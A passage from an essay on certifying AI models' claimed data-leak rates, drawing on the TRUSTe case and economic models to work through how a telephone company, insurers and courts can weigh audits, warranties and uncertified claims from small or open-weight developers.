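In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013 while telling the public that it checked every member each year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case, eight years after Edelman's first findings.

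A model in Bertomeu and Marinovic's *Disclosure of Hard vs. Soft Information* (2011) suggests why bad sites might seek seals more eagerly than good ones. In the model, managers can pay to certify some facts about a company but not others, and untruthful managers are more likely to certify the facts that can be certified. A developer that understates its leak rate might likewise collect certificates for easily proved things, such as having a written incident policy. The telephone company should give no credit for a certificate that doesn't cover leaks.

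### What buyers, insurers and courts can do

The telephone company can replace much of this guesswork with a contract that requires the developer to list every outside test it has commissioned in the past two years, including failed tests and tests it stopped early, and to pay damages if the list is incomplete. In market (a), the company could use an honest list to judge whether the claim's chance of being true is closer to 38% or 13%.

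The company can use the resulting number to decide whether to run its own identity check. Suppose the check costs $30,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of losses if the developer's claim is false, but is worth almost nothing if the claim is true. The check is then worth running if the claim has more than a 30% chance of being false. A certificate in market (a) reduces that chance to 8%, so the company could drop the check. In market (b), a missing certificate raises the chance from 40% to 45%, and the company should keep the check either way.

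Insurers have to set a price rather than choose between two options. Suppose an insurer expects to pay out $10,000 a year on a customer if the developer's claim is true and $100,000 if it is false. With no certification at all, and a 60% chance that the claim is true, the fair premium before expenses is $46,000.

| Market | Fair premium with a certificate | Fair premium without one |
|---|---|---|
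| (a) | $17,000 | $74,000 |
| (b) | $16,000 | $50,000 |
| (c) | $64,000 | $33,000 |

An insurer that automatically gave certified customers a lower price would do well in the first two markets. In market (c), it would attract the riskiest customers and charge them the least. Insurers can notice this more easily than most buyers because they can compare losses among certified and uncertified customers, much as Edelman compared websites. But they would need many customers to do so, and would miss leaks that nobody reports.

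Courts have less need to guess, since they can usually order a developer to hand over its test results. But if a failed audit can hurt the developer in court and having no audit can't, a cautious lawyer may advise it not to test. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a risk a company has documented but not addressed can do it more damage than one it never acknowledged. SB 813 makes an audit relevant in court but doesn't require one, so it doesn't remove the incentive not to test.

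A court could reduce the temptation to avoid testing by asking whether a reasonable developer would have commissioned a test, given what was available and affordable when it sold the model. Deliberate ignorance would then be evidence of carelessness. The court would have to avoid judging a 2026 sale by the standards of 2030, when leak tests may be cheap and common.

A developer can also back its claim with a warranty. Grossman's second argument is that when a product's quality is too costly to verify but its failures are easy to see, buyers should be suspicious of a seller whose warranty offers less than full cover. Suppose the developer promises to pay $2,000 for every leaked record. With 20,000 attempts a year, it would pay $40,000 if the model leaked at the claimed limit and $200,000 if it leaked five times as often.

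However, leaks are often hard to see. If the telephone company discovers only one in ten, those costs fall to $4,000 and $20,000, and a dishonest developer might accept them to win the sale. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) similarly explain that professionals seldom offer warranties because customers struggle to judge the service even after they have received it.

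### Developers who can't afford an audit

Discounting uncertified claims seems to penalize developers for lacking money, since a small developer with a safe model may be unable to pay for an audit. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often earn nothing from most of their users. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* described the same problem with web seals, which questionable sites could buy even though trustworthy ones perhaps couldn't afford them.

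The harm could spread beyond individual developers. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that introducing certification can make the market for uncertified products collapse. In their analysis, most of the damage comes from the effect on the market rather than directly from the cost of certification. If cautious buyers all move to certified models, good uncertified developers may be unable to charge enough to stay in business.

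A buyer who discounts every developer's uncertified claim equally is making a mistake. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 developers in market (a) are too small to afford an audit, so none of those 200 applies, though 120 of them are telling the truth. The applicants then all come from the 800 large developers, and they include all 480 large developers whose claims are true.

| | True claims without a certificate | False claims without a certificate | Chance that the claim is true |
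|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | 24 | 280 | 8% |
| Small developers | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Both together | 144 | 360 | 29% |

A buyer who knows that small developers can't afford the audit should not discount their claims at all, while an uncertified large developer deserves far more suspicion than the 29% figure warrants. This assumes that small developers tell the truth as often as large ones, which nobody has shown. If buyers discounted small companies' uncertified claims less, a large developer might sell a doubtful model through a small subsidiary, so buyers should also check who owns the company.

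A careful buyer who treats certified and uncertified developers fairly will still prefer a certified claim with a 92% chance of being true to an uncertified one with a 60% chance. The telephone company can't ignore this difference out of sympathy for a small developer, because subscribers lose just as much privacy when a small company's model leaks.

Cheaper evidence would help more. Suppose the telephone company runs a set of saved attacks that 90% of developers with true claims pass, as do 50% of those with false claims. If a small developer passed, its claim would have a 73% chance of being true. A government or industry fund could also pay for small developers' audits. That would help honest developers, and it would make a missing certificate more informative, because a developer who turned down a free audit could not blame the cost.

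Anyone can test an open-weight model's exact weights, so researchers can check one another's results without the developer's permission. The telephone company can also keep its own copy, which the developer can't change. But attackers can practice on their own copies for as long as they like, and whoever runs the model can remove its safeguards.

Companies that use the same open-weight model could share the cost of testing it, though some would probably wait for the others to pay. Each would still need a smaller test of its own finished service, including the prompt, filters and tools it added. Until the telephone company has that evidence, it can keep its identity check in place and buy from a small developer at a price that reflects the remaining doubt.
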